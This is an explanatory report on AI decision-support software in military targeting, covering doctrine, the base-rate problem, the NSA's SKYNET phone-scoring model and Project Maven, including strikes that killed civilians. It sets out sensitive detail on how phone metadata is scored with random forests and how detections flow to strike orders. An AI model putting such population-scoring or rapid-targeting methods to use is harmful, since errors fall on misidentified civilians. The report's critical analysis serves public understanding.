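# AI decision support in military targeting, and where surveillance becomes targeting

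## How surveillance data becomes a target, and who decides at each step

AI decision support in military targeting is the use of software to analyse intelligence data and suggest which people, vehicles or buildings an armed force might attack. The software does not fire weapons; staff officers read its output, and a commander decides whether to strike. Armed forces have used computers for this kind of work for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems learn patterns from large collections of examples, and armed forces run them on more phone records, drone video, satellite images and informants' reports than any staff could review.

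In military use, "targeting" is a much longer procedure than aiming a weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US manual on the subject, defines it as choosing and ranking targets and matching a response to each, and this work begins before a war starts. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) defines a target as any person, group, place or object that a military action could affect, lethally or otherwise, so a local leader whom officers only hope to persuade can be one. The doctrine also warns that calling something a target does not make it lawful to attack.

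### Seven steps from a recording to a strike

The US and NATO manuals both divide targeting into six phases based on the commander's work: set aims, develop targets, choose means, decide, carry out, and assess. This section follows the data instead, in seven steps: collection, storing and linking, finding patterns, nomination, validation, approval and strike, and assessment. Suppose an army suspects an enemy group of keeping rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a town.

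The first step is collection. Intelligence officers decide what to record, within the commander's priorities, and gather it from drones, satellites, phone intercepts and informants. For the warehouse, they might collect a month of drone video and the location records of every phone in the district. Image software can mark the lorries in the video as it arrives.

Analysts then store the records and work out which of them concern the same lorry, phone or person. Software can do much of this linking, for example by listing the number plate from a checkpoint, the phone in the driver's pocket and the lorry in the video under one entry.

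Analysts can use a month of linked records to build a pattern of life, meaning a record of a person's or place's routine movements and contacts. They compare it with routines they already associate with the enemy. Software can make the same comparison for everyone in the district at once. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) describe how a person can come up as a potential target because his routine correlates with those of other suspects. The match is only a correlation, and the driver may visit the warehouse every Tuesday because he delivers flour.

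Nomination means proposing a person or place as a target. US doctrine uses the word for two separate acts. When staff identify the warehouse as a possible target, they make a "target development nomination" and open an electronic folder on it. Much later, after it has passed its checks, a commander of air, land or sea forces nominates it again, this time for attack within a set period. Software matters most for the first nomination, because it can produce many names and places.

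Validation means checking that a nominated target is a lawful military objective and that the data on it are current. In NATO, a board chaired by the force commander or a delegate does this, with operations, intelligence and legal staff. The board must also check whether the sources are accurate and credible. It can put the warehouse on the target list, with or without restrictions, or on the no-strike list, which covers hospitals, schools and other protected places. Software can present the supporting records to the board. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) doubts that relying on one system's output alone could satisfy the law during validation.

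US forces have an optional check called vetting, in which intelligence agencies review targets that staff could easily have misread. A commander can proceed despite an agency's doubts. In a 2018 manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against vetting every target because the agencies lacked the capacity. Software that increases the number of nominated targets will make this shortage worse unless checking also gets faster.

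At the approval step, an authorised commander decides whether a validated target may be struck. Before that, specialists match a weapon to the warehouse and estimate the harm to people nearby. Some commentators hope software will improve those estimates by mapping infrastructure such as water mains and power lines. Under US doctrine, no "mechanistic or numeric process" may settle the matter by itself. The commander can accept, reject or change the ranked list of targets, and if the likely civilian harm passes a set level, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The unit that receives the order must still confirm that it has the right target in the right place. Software helps here by tracking moving targets and showing which weapons are available.

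After the strike, intelligence and operations staff assess what it destroyed, whether it had the effect they wanted and whether to attack again. NATO also requires them to track civilian casualties. Software can help estimate the damage, and what the staff learn goes back into the database for the next round of targeting.

| Step | Phase of the US and NATO cycle | What the step produces |
|---|---|---|
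| Collection | All phases; the commander sets priorities in phase 1 | Video, images, intercepts, reports |
| Storing and linking | Phase 2, often from databases older than the operation | One entry per phone, person, vehicle or place |
| Finding patterns | Phase 2 | A pattern of life, sometimes a score |
| Nomination | Phase 2 | A target folder |
| Validation | Phase 2, with another check in phase 5 | A place on a target list or the no-strike list |
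| Approval and strike | Phase 3 (means), phase 4 (decision), phase 5 (execution) | A ranked list, orders, the attack |
| Assessment | Phase 6 | Estimates of damage and casualties, advice on striking again |

Four of the seven steps fall within phase 2. A commander approves or rejects targets in phase 4, after other people, and perhaps software, have decided what is on the list.

Many strikes go through the chain quickly. The steps above describe deliberate targeting, which is used against targets the staff knew about in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standard of care in both, but accept that staff may know less about a fleeting target when they attack it.

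### Four kinds of software called "AI"

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that people debating these systems should drop the term, because a criticism that is fair to one system often does not apply to another. The advice is sound for targeting, where "AI" covers at least four kinds of software that fail in different ways.

Image detection software finds objects in pictures and video. It measures how closely a shape matches objects people labelled "missile" in its training data, rather than applying a written rule for what a missile looks like. It may therefore mistake a drainpipe seen from the wrong angle for a missile, and an enemy who knows this can put out decoys.

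Data fusion joins records from many sources. MetaConstellation, a product of the US company Palantir, takes in satellite images, radar, ship signals and social media posts, and alerts users when conditions they have set are met. The characteristic mistake is joining records that don't belong together. If the software links a phone to the wrong man, the error carries through every later step.

Scoring systems rank people by how closely the data on them (their calls, their contacts, how often they move house) resemble the data on known members of an armed group. Humans then choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags someone. With a lower threshold, the system misses fewer of the people the army is looking for but wrongly flags more people, who are called false positives.

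Language models translate, summarise and answer questions in ordinary prose. Primer markets software that takes intercepted Russian radio traffic, filters out the noise, translates the speech and summarises it in a few points. Wood and colleagues use this product to show that the risks differ between AI systems. Ethnic bias is a serious worry with face recognition of the kind Clearview AI offered to Ukraine, but hardly one with Primer's product, where the danger is that a poorly trained model mistakes a harmless local expression for something sinister. One US start-up has gone further and advertised a chatbot that helps choose the munition for a given target.

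Outputs of all four kinds also differ in whether they describe or recommend. The ICRC contrasts software that classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle with software that reports, at 85% confidence, an enemy battle tank that poses a threat and advises hitting it with long-range artillery. The recommendation combines several judgements that different people used to make in turn: what the object is, whose it is, whether it is dangerous, and what to do about it. An officer who receives these judgements together can do little except decide whether to trust the recommendation.

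### Where watching becomes targeting

A score does not determine what people may do with it. Suppose the flour driver scores 0.8 out of 1. One officer might take that as a reason to keep a drone over his house for a week, and another as a reason to put him on a target list, though both used the same software, data and threshold. Wood and colleagues note in a footnote that a system for intelligence analysis and a system for nominating targets can make exactly the same mistakes equally often, and that only the use of the output makes the targeting system's mistakes graver.

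An invented example shows how much graver the software's errors become when a surveillance list is used for targeting. A district has a million phone users, of whom 100 are fighters. The software finds 90 of the fighters and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other people. Even with this excellent error rate, about 1,000 of the roughly 1,090 names on the list are wrong. The list is still useful for surveillance, since it narrows a million people down to about a thousand. The errors waste analysts' time and intrude on the lives of a thousand people who did nothing, which is a real harm but one that the army can stop. If the army attacked everyone on the list, it would kill about eleven civilians for each fighter. The same software can serve both uses without any change to its code, so an accuracy figure means little without knowing what the list is for.

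There is no clear line between surveillance and targeting in doctrine either. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treat a target's traits as the basis for both surveillance and attack. Staff open an electronic folder when they first identify a possible target, long before validation, and the same folder later holds the intelligence, planning and legal material. The Joint Chiefs also want commanders to weigh the intelligence they would lose by striking. A person can therefore be both a source of information and a candidate for attack until someone decides whether to strike.

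This leaves armed forces some freedom in how they describe their software. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE presents the Israeli army's systems as confined to intelligence gathering, on the ground that human checks and legal review come afterwards. But a system that produces a list of people or places to consider for attack is doing nomination, whatever the phase is called. Nomination is the most defensible place for the boundary, because there the question changes from what a person is doing to whether the army may strike him. The value of that boundary still depends on the steps that follow. Thorough validation treats a nomination as a proposal and can still remove a false positive, but when officers approve names in bulk, the real decision was made earlier, when someone set the threshold.

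### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Dorsey and Bo (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that public debate about AI in war has mostly concerned autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives people information, predictions or recommendations, but does not itself release a weapon.

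Blanchard and Bruun compare autonomous weapons with decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon works only during the execution of a mission, where it carries out a decision that people made beforehand in general terms, such as to hit any radar that gives off a certain signal. Decision support can be used at any stage from the search for targets to the assessment of damage, though they consider its use for setting a campaign's overall aims still mostly a hope. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a family car for a military vehicle, it attacks the car unless something stops it, whereas the same error by a decision-support system causes harm only when a person believes the output and acts on it. The legal judgement also happens at a different moment. The user of an autonomous weapon has to judge the attack before switching the weapon on, and the facts may change while it is out. The user of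 decision support judges with the software's version of the facts on the screen, which may be wrong in ways that he cannot see.

The technology inside a system does not determine whether it is an autonomous weapon or decision support. Some experts count landmines as autonomous weapons, although landmines contain no AI. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile uses image recognition, trained on more than 800,000 frames, to lock on to a target without its operator in an emergency. Comparable software in a headquarters would be decision support. The US Patriot air-defence system can be either. In manual mode, the system selects a target and an operator decides whether to engage it, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages by itself.

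Blanchard and Bruun warn that an operator who passively approves whatever the system presents has, in practice, turned decision support into an autonomous weapon. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens human judgement, which is disputed.

### Three duties under the law of armed conflict

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, limits whom and what an armed force may attack, and how. Three of its duties apply to the warehouse.

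Distinction is the duty to attack only military objectives. The army may treat the warehouse as a military objective if it holds rockets, but not if it holds flour, even if the owner supports the enemy. Civilians lose their protection when they take a direct part in the fighting. Under the NATO doctrine, staff who doubt whether a normally civilian object is helping the enemy must presume that it is not. The United States recorded a reservation in the same document in 2021, denying that customary law contains any such presumption. The disagreement matters for software because a score expresses doubt. If the warehouse is scored as 60% likely to hold rockets, someone has to specify what an officer should do.

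Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military gain. If the warehouse holds two old rockets and forty families live in the flats above it, the army must not attack, even though the rockets are a lawful target. The law provides no formula for weighing military gain against civilian harm.

Precautions are the feasible steps an armed force must take to verify a target and spare civilians. For example, an officer asks for new footage, sees that a market fills the street every morning, and moves the attack to the middle of the night. If the crew then see people sleeping in the stalls, they call off the attack.

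The ICRC holds that people must make all three judgements, using software as one source of information among others, and that they and their commanders are legally responsible.

### The case for and the case against

One argument for these systems is that armies collect more data than people can review. An army that records a month of video and watches a tenth of it may have footage proving that a building is a school and not know it. The law requires commanders to consider the information available to them, and the ICRC accepts that software that processes more of it could help them comply, if armed forces design and use it properly. By some estimates, the software could also cut the time needed to find and analyse a target from hours to minutes, which matters when a rocket launcher is about to fire or move. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* records that supporters also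 expect fewer human errors and less harm to civilians. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, adds that the same tools would help with almost any military task that involves analysing large amounts of mixed data and making repeated decisions.

Critics answer that people would often have caught mistakes in the time saved. The Canadian think tank CIGI, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, warns that when recommendations arrive faster than staff can question them, human judgement becomes a procedure. Automation bias, the habit of following a machine's advice when one could have known better, adds to this risk. Armies themselves have found that slowing down, which soldiers call "tactical patience", reduces civilian deaths. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, is particularly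 concerned about proportionality, where a calculated figure can replace a judgement that no calculation can make. Learning software also fails in ways that testers did not foresee, and in war an enemy tries to make it fail. Even if software improves accuracy, wrong strikes can increase because faster targeting allows more attacks. For example, if software halves the share of wrong targets but the army strikes three times as often, the number of wrong strikes rises by half.

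## The SKYNET programme, phone records and drone strikes

SKYNET was a programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications abroad. In 2012 NSA analysts used software to score about 55 million phones in Pakistan. A high score meant that a phone's owner travelled and made calls much as al-Qaeda's couriers did. US drones were then killing suspected militants in Pakistan, sometimes without anyone in the US government knowing their names. Critics later suspected that the US had used the scores to help choose whom to kill. Most public knowledge of SKYNET comes from two sets of slides that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked and the news site The Intercept (2015) published.

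### How the NSA scored 55 million phones

Al-Qaeda's leaders distrusted phones and sent many messages by courier, so the NSA could find a leader by tracking a courier. The CIA had found Osama bin Laden's hiding place this way.

SKYNET used phone metadata, which shows which phones took part in a call, when, and which mobile masts they used, but not what was said. The NSA acquired these records in bulk from Pakistan's major phone companies. The Intercept's *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics* (2015), the more general of the two slide sets, lists what analysts looked for. They asked, for example, who had travelled from Peshawar to Lahore or Faisalabad and back in the past month, and whom the traveller called on arrival. They also looked for people who swapped SIM cards or handsets, often switched their phones off, or only received calls. All these habits have innocent explanations.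 Families share handsets, and someone short of money may only receive calls because the caller pays.

The other set, The Intercept's *SKYNET: Courier Detection via Machine Learning* (2015), describes how the analysts turned such habits into a score. They gave each phone 80 numbers, called features, such as how many masts it had connected to. They also had seven known examples, each a phone number and SIM identity linked to a courier for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They first averaged the couriers' features and looked for phones close to that average, but this worked badly. To catch half of the known couriers, they had to flag 20% of everyone else, which across Pakistan would have meant 11 million phones.

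The analysts then tried a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a phone has connected to more than a certain number of masts, and is built from a different random part of the data. A phone's score rises with the number of trees that classify it as a courier's. The analysts trained the forest on six of the seven couriers and a random sample of Pakistani phones, whose owners they assumed to be innocent. They then checked whether it could pick out the seventh courier, and repeated the test, holding out each courier in turn. With the score threshold low enough to catch half the couriers, the software wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones.

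To get more examples, the analysts searched NSA intelligence reports for the word "courier", extracted the mobile numbers and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these to the training data cut the false-positive rate to 0.008%. This improvement is hard to judge because the analysts described no check that the extra phones belonged to couriers, and they had chosen them partly for the kind of travel the model was supposed to detect.

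Finally, the analysts ran the model on all 55 million phones and ranked the results. The NSA was already monitoring 21 of the top 500, compared with fewer than one expected by chance, and the analysts concluded that they were "on the right track". This is weak evidence that the model could find couriers, because the analysts' chance figure implies that the NSA was monitoring about 70,000 phones in Pakistan, and it can hardly have believed that they all belonged to couriers. For the phones the NSA was not yet monitoring, the analysts reported only that many had interesting travel patterns.

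Ahmad Zaidan, the Islamabad bureau chief of the broadcaster Al Jazeera, who had interviewed bin Laden, was among those with high scores. Hosni and Vulpiani (2017) write in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data* that he had the highest probability of being a courier. The NSA claimed only that his phone scored highest among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, and its analysts marked their identification of him as "PROB", apparently short for "probably". They used him to demonstrate what SKYNET could do. Their slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied to The Intercept. It also gave him a number from a US database of terrorism suspects, so US officials had probably suspected him before SKYNET scored him.

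Whether the result was a mistake depends on what the software was meant to detect. Hosni and Vulpiani point out that Zaidan was "linked" to al-Qaeda, in the sense that he met its leaders. He met them as a reporter, but call records show only a person's journeys and calls, not the reasons for them.

### Why a low error rate can give a list that is mostly wrong

If the NSA had flagged every phone above the threshold, a false-positive rate of 0.18% would have meant 99,000 wrongly flagged phones (55,000,000 × 0.0018). The lower rate of 0.008% would have meant 4,400 (55,000,000 × 0.00008). The share of the list that was wrong would also depend on the number of real couriers, which the analysts did not give. The model caught half of the couriers, so if there were 100, the list would have included 50 of them and either 99,000 or 4,400 innocent phone owners. Even at the lower rate, about 99% of the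 list would have been wrong.

| Real couriers (assumed) | Couriers on the list | Share of the list that is wrong, at a 0.18% false-positive rate | Share of the list that is wrong, at a 0.008% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 99.95% | 98.9% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 99.5% | 89.8% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 95.2% | 46.8% |

These figures seem inconsistent with an error rate of 0.008% because people easily confuse two rates. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent people's phones that the software flags, here 4,400 out of 55 million. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged phones that belong to innocent people, here 4,400 out of 4,450.

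For N phones, C couriers, a false-positive rate f and a miss rate m, the share of the list that is wrong is f(N − C) / [f(N − C) + (1 − m)C]. When C is tiny compared with N, most of the list is wrong unless f is tiny too. At the 0.008% false-positive rate, half of the list would be right only if about 8,800 couriers in Pakistan were working for al-Qaeda's leaders.

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the thing it detects is. The problem affects any system that scores a whole population, including civilian screening systems and Lavender, which Israel later used in Gaza. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) used a survey to estimate the false-positive rate people would think justifiable in screening air passengers. At the estimated rate of 12.7%, staff across the EU would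 need to make about 140,000 manual checks a day.

The totals of 99,000 and 4,400 follow from the NSA's figures, but they are rough. They count phones, and one person may own several. The analysts measured the error rates on a sample of 100,000 phones, so the 0.008% rate is based on about eight false alarms, and "half the couriers" means three or four of seven. The analysts also examined the top 100 and top 500 scores rather than all those above the threshold. The slides do not indicate that the NSA ever drew up a list of 99,000 suspects.

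### Whether the scores led to strikes

In February 2016 Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup argued in the technology magazine Ars Technica that the method was unsound and may have led to the deaths of innocent people. According to Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016), they thought the NSA might have mislabelled thousands of innocent Pakistanis. They went much further and suggested that many of the people US drones had killed may have been innocent.

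Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, objected that there were "very few 'known terrorists'" with which to train and test a model, according to The Hacker News' *NSA's Top-Secret SKYNET May Be Killing Thousands of Innocent Civilians With Drones* (2016). He was also concerned that the NSA might have tested the model on the records it had used for training, which makes any model look better than it is. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* reports that he called the agency's methods "ridiculously optimistic".

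The concern about reused records seems only partly fair, since the analysts left each courier's records out of training in turn. Ball's point about numbers is harder to answer. All seven couriers served the same small leadership circle, so finding one after training on the other six is poor evidence that the model could find couriers who behaved differently.

Hosni and Vulpiani add that a false-positive rate of 0.008% would be exceptionally good in a spam filter but is far from good enough when the result could be a defamatory accusation or a death.

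The main reply to Grothoff and Porup came from Martin Robbins of The Guardian, who questioned whether and how the NSA's results entered into targeting decisions, as Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* recounts. The purpose of the search supports him, because an agency looking for al-Qaeda's leaders has a good reason to follow a courier and little reason to kill him before he has led it to them. The NSA's broader slide set also described a "human in the loop" who evaluated and prioritised the travel reports, and the courier model was one item in a long list of tools. On this reading, a high score led to more surveillance.

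No public document shows a strike based on a SKYNET score alone. According to Just Security, metadata was more likely one of several sources that analysts and commanders used. The NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used information about the people SKYNET identified, so Just Security's view is plausible but unproven.

Zaidan sued the US government in 2017, arguing that his appearance in the slides meant he was probably on the "Kill List", the popular name for the list of people the United States had approved for killing or capture. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claim in 2018. In *Zaidan v. Trump*, she wrote that he had not alleged that anyone on the SKYNET list had been a target of lethal action, and that the link between the two lists was speculation. Because she ruled on his allegations before the government had to disclose any evidence,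 the decision does not establish that SKYNET never contributed to a strike. She let a second journalist, Bilal Abdul Kareem, continue because he had narrowly survived five aerial attacks in Syria. An appeals court later dismissed Kareem's case for lack of standing (Klehm, 2021, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*).

Even a correct match would not have settled whether a person was a lawful target. Just Security notes that membership of a suspect network is not enough by itself, and that whether a civilian is taking a direct part in fighting depends mostly on what he does. Metadata instead shows whom he knows and where he goes. The dispute over what to presume in case of doubt covers people as well as buildings. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions presumes that a person is a civilian if there is doubt, but the US Defense Department's manual on the law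 of war denies that customary law contains this presumption.

### Signature strikes and Hayden's remark

Critics readily believed that surveillance scores were linked to killing because the United States was already attacking people for how they behaved. A signature strike targets unidentified people whose behaviour fits a pattern, or "signature", associated with militants. Zenko, in *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, dates the policy to early 2008, when President Bush allowed attacks on convoys that looked like those of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run. President Obama was uneasy when he learned of the practice but let it continue in Pakistan, and in 2012 he authorised it in Yemen.

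The Los Angeles Times reported in 2010 that the CIA could rely on "pattern of life" analysis to attack suspects whose names it did not know (quoted in emptywheel, *"Pattern of Life" Drone Strikes*, 2010). NSA analysts used the same phrase for what SKYNET measured. In both programmes, officials drew conclusions about people they did not know from those people's routines.

In 2013, the investigative newsroom ProPublica collected officials' accounts of signature strikes, which differed widely on how much evidence a strike required. Some officials spoke of days of drone surveillance and of men assembling a car bomb, while others mentioned armed men getting into pickup trucks and heading for the Afghan border. Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, gave the definition as "a male between the ages of 20 and 40". A drone crew could see most of these signatures, and none of the officials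 mentioned a score from phone records.

Michael Hayden came closer to confirming the link. He directed the NSA until 2005 and the CIA from 2006 to 2009, and signature strikes began during his time at the CIA. In a debate at Johns Hopkins University in April 2014, he agreed that metadata could reveal "everything" about a person and added, "We kill people based on metadata." People usually quote that sentence without the next one, in which he denied that the government did this with "this metadata". According to ABC News' *Ex-NSA Chief* (2014), he apparently meant the phone records of Americans.

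Hayden's remark is good evidence that phone records contributed to killings abroad, but it does not show how. A phone's signal can help a drone crew find a man whom officials have already chosen, and ABC News noted that The Intercept had earlier reported that the government tracked targets this way. Phone records can also help officials choose the man, which is what critics feared from SKYNET. Hayden did not say which use he meant, and he had left both agencies before the NSA's analysts presented their results in 2012.

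Officials counted the dead in a way that made either kind of mistake hard to find afterwards. The New York Times, which Zenko quotes, reported that the Obama administration counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Under that rule, officials would normally record a man they had mistaken for a militant as a militant killed.

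## Project Maven, from sorting drone video to nominating targets

Project Maven is a US Defense Department programme that started in 2017 with software for finding objects in drone video. By 2026 its main product, the Maven Smart System, let an officer select an object the software had detected, choose a weapon and order the strike from one screen. US officials openly describe Maven as a targeting tool, whereas SKYNET's link to killings is disputed. Officials rarely disclose which strikes Maven contributed to, so outsiders know little about whether it has made strikes more or less dangerous to civilians.

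### Finding objects in drone video

In Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a congressional committee that analysts typically spent sixteen hours a day searching the footage for tiny anomalies. Maven's engineers wanted software to search the footage first and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared.

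Much of what the public knows about Maven's early years comes from journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Kraus (2026) reviews in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. Marine colonel Drew Cukor proposed the project. To win support, one of his colleagues paid a start-up $120,000 for a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared in a drone video. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work liked the demonstration, approved Maven in April 2017 and wanted it in use by the end of the year.

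The team met the deadline by sending the software to US special operations troops in Somalia, who found it useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes pick out people and vehicles. During one raid it detected someone hiding in the bushes whom nobody watching the video had seen, but more than half of its detections were wrong. Manson also puts the first models' accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and at times below 10%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). Error rates this high may be tolerable in a tool that tells an analyst where to look, but not in one that supplies targets.

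Google supplied some of the early image recognition. When its employees found out in 2018, many protested, and the company decided not to renew its contract. It also promised not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, but dropped that promise less than seven years later. The protest had less effect on Maven than on Google. Kraus recounts that Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and that the Maven team then kept using them, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020.

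### How a detection becomes a strike order

Early users saw Maven's detections inside whatever program they already used to watch drone video. From 2018 Cukor worked with Palantir and a few other organisations on a single platform for the video, the detections and other data. This platform became the Maven Smart System. In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, began testing it for targeting.

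*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the corps' work with the software, describes the friction this caused among intelligence staff, who had expected the money to pay for better analysis but saw much of it go to helping artillery find targets. Maven moved from surveillance into targeting when officers decided that it should serve the artillery.

US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version of the system in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The system shows the sources a targeting officer might need on one map, including drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents. When image detection finds a possible target in a live feed, the system draws a yellow box around it. Staff can correct the software's labels, and they can ask questions about the data in ordinary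 language through a language model, which was at first Anthropic's Claude.

In public demonstrations, the user selects a detected object, and the system proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user can compare each option's time to strike, distance and fuel needs, then picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same feeds. According to the blog Awesome Capital (2026), Stanley summed up the procedure at a Palantir conference in March 2026 as "Left click, right click, left click". Before Maven, he said, people moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

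Selecting the yellow box is a nomination in the targeting cycle. CSIS's account of the demonstrations moves directly from that selection to the choice of weapon, with no validation in between. Probasco gives a more reassuring description of the corps' exercises, in which staff filtered possible targets down to lawful ones and the software then sent strike requests up the chain of command for approval.

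An exercise in the corps' Scarlet Dragon series shows how a target travels from the software to a weapon. According to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, detection software found training equipment at bases in North Carolina and Nevada. Staff sent targets to the fire-control computers of an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds. They also passed a target through an air operations centre to a B-52 bomber crew, who dropped live bombs on the range in North Carolina. The corps showed that it could get approval for a sensitive target within two hours.

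People probably vary a lot in how closely they check the software's output. One officer described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm, "Accept. Accept. Accept." The quotation as Kraus gives it doesn't show whether he was confirming that shapes were lorries, in which case the speed may be harmless, or approving targets in bulk. By contrast, Probasco found operators who switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling. General Chris Donahue, who had expanded Maven's early support for Ukraine as the corps' commander, later agreed that Maven was a weapons system and said that "ultimately" all of it would become automated. Maven is still decision support as long as a person has to order each strike.

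The corps began using Maven in a real war in 2022, when it started passing locations to Ukrainian forces. It sent about 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest. Each location came with an elevation and a time. The Ukrainians fired rockets at these locations, but the Americans called them "points of interest" because "targets" would have implied that the United States was fighting Russia.

### More users, and what the Pentagon says they gain

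In September 2026 James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said that more than 100,000 people used the Maven Smart System. It had about 50,000 users in January, before the war with Iran, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Only some of them choose targets. Stanley now wants to connect the military's supply chains to Maven as well. He credits it with replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

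Maven's funding has also become more secure. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which has its own regular place in the budget. The Pentagon asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in the 2027 budget. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, from the U.S. Army, quotes an official as saying that the military was fielding Maven "so fast" that instructors needed to deliver training as quickly as possible. The Army was then developing a standard eight-hour course for operators.

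The Pentagon argues that Maven helps commanders make better decisions faster. The evidence that it saves time is reasonably good. Cukor recalls that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it, and joining the feeds on one map would plainly help with the gathering. As evidence that decisions are better, officials mostly cite speed again, such as Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets struck in 38 days in Iran. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it infers this from people's ability to check the labels and gives no measurement of decision quality.

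Some of the people who built Maven believe it saves civilian lives. In 2021 a US drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. A team member later wrote that they would have lived if not for the project's delays, which he blamed on Google's resistance. Software might have spotted something the crew missed. Kraus accepts that AI can save lives in this way but thinks its overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear, partly because efficient targeting may tempt commanders to order more strikes.

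### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known figure for Maven's efficiency comes from Probasco. She writes that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the targeting cell many regard as the most efficient in US military history, the one that handled urgent targets during the US invasion of Iraq. The corps's cell had about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 staff supporting the Iraq cell.

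Probasco does not define "performance" or explain how anyone compared the two cells. The corps commander judged the project by how efficient its targeting was, so the measure was probably how many targets the staff could process, or how quickly. Her study examined how the Army and its suppliers built the system and did not aim to test it. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. Many of those interviewed had helped create Maven.

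The two cells also did different work. The corps rehearsed with simulations and then fired at practice targets, while the Iraq cell had to find an enemy hiding among civilians. An exercise can show that 20 people can move a target from detection to firing unit as fast as a much larger staff once did, but not how often they would attack the wrong building in a real town. Probasco reports no error rate for either cell.

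Probasco does not specify whether the headcount of 20 includes any of the people who worked on the software or built and maintained its detection models. At least 21 companies worked on the software, and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises. Satellites and communications also improved in the twenty years between the two cells, so Maven was not the only change. The comparison is decent evidence that the software removed a great deal of clerical work, but it does not support a stronger claim.

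Officials have since made the claim bolder. Probasco wrote that Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target. Vice Admiral Whitworth, who then ran the agency responsible for Maven's image detection, described 1,000 an hour as something the system could already do. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that he also said the 20 people had exceeded the 2,000. If 20 people made 1,000 decisions an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That may be enough to dismiss a tractor that the software mistook for a tank, but it is too short to request and study new footage of a house.

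### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US cameras were pointing at his compound. Drawing on Manson's book, Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven detected a vehicle human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack.

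Three men were in the van that US aircraft hit. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died. Their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat lost his right hand, and surgeons later amputated part of the arm. His left hand was also badly injured. He said they had finished work at an olive press and the other two were driving him home.

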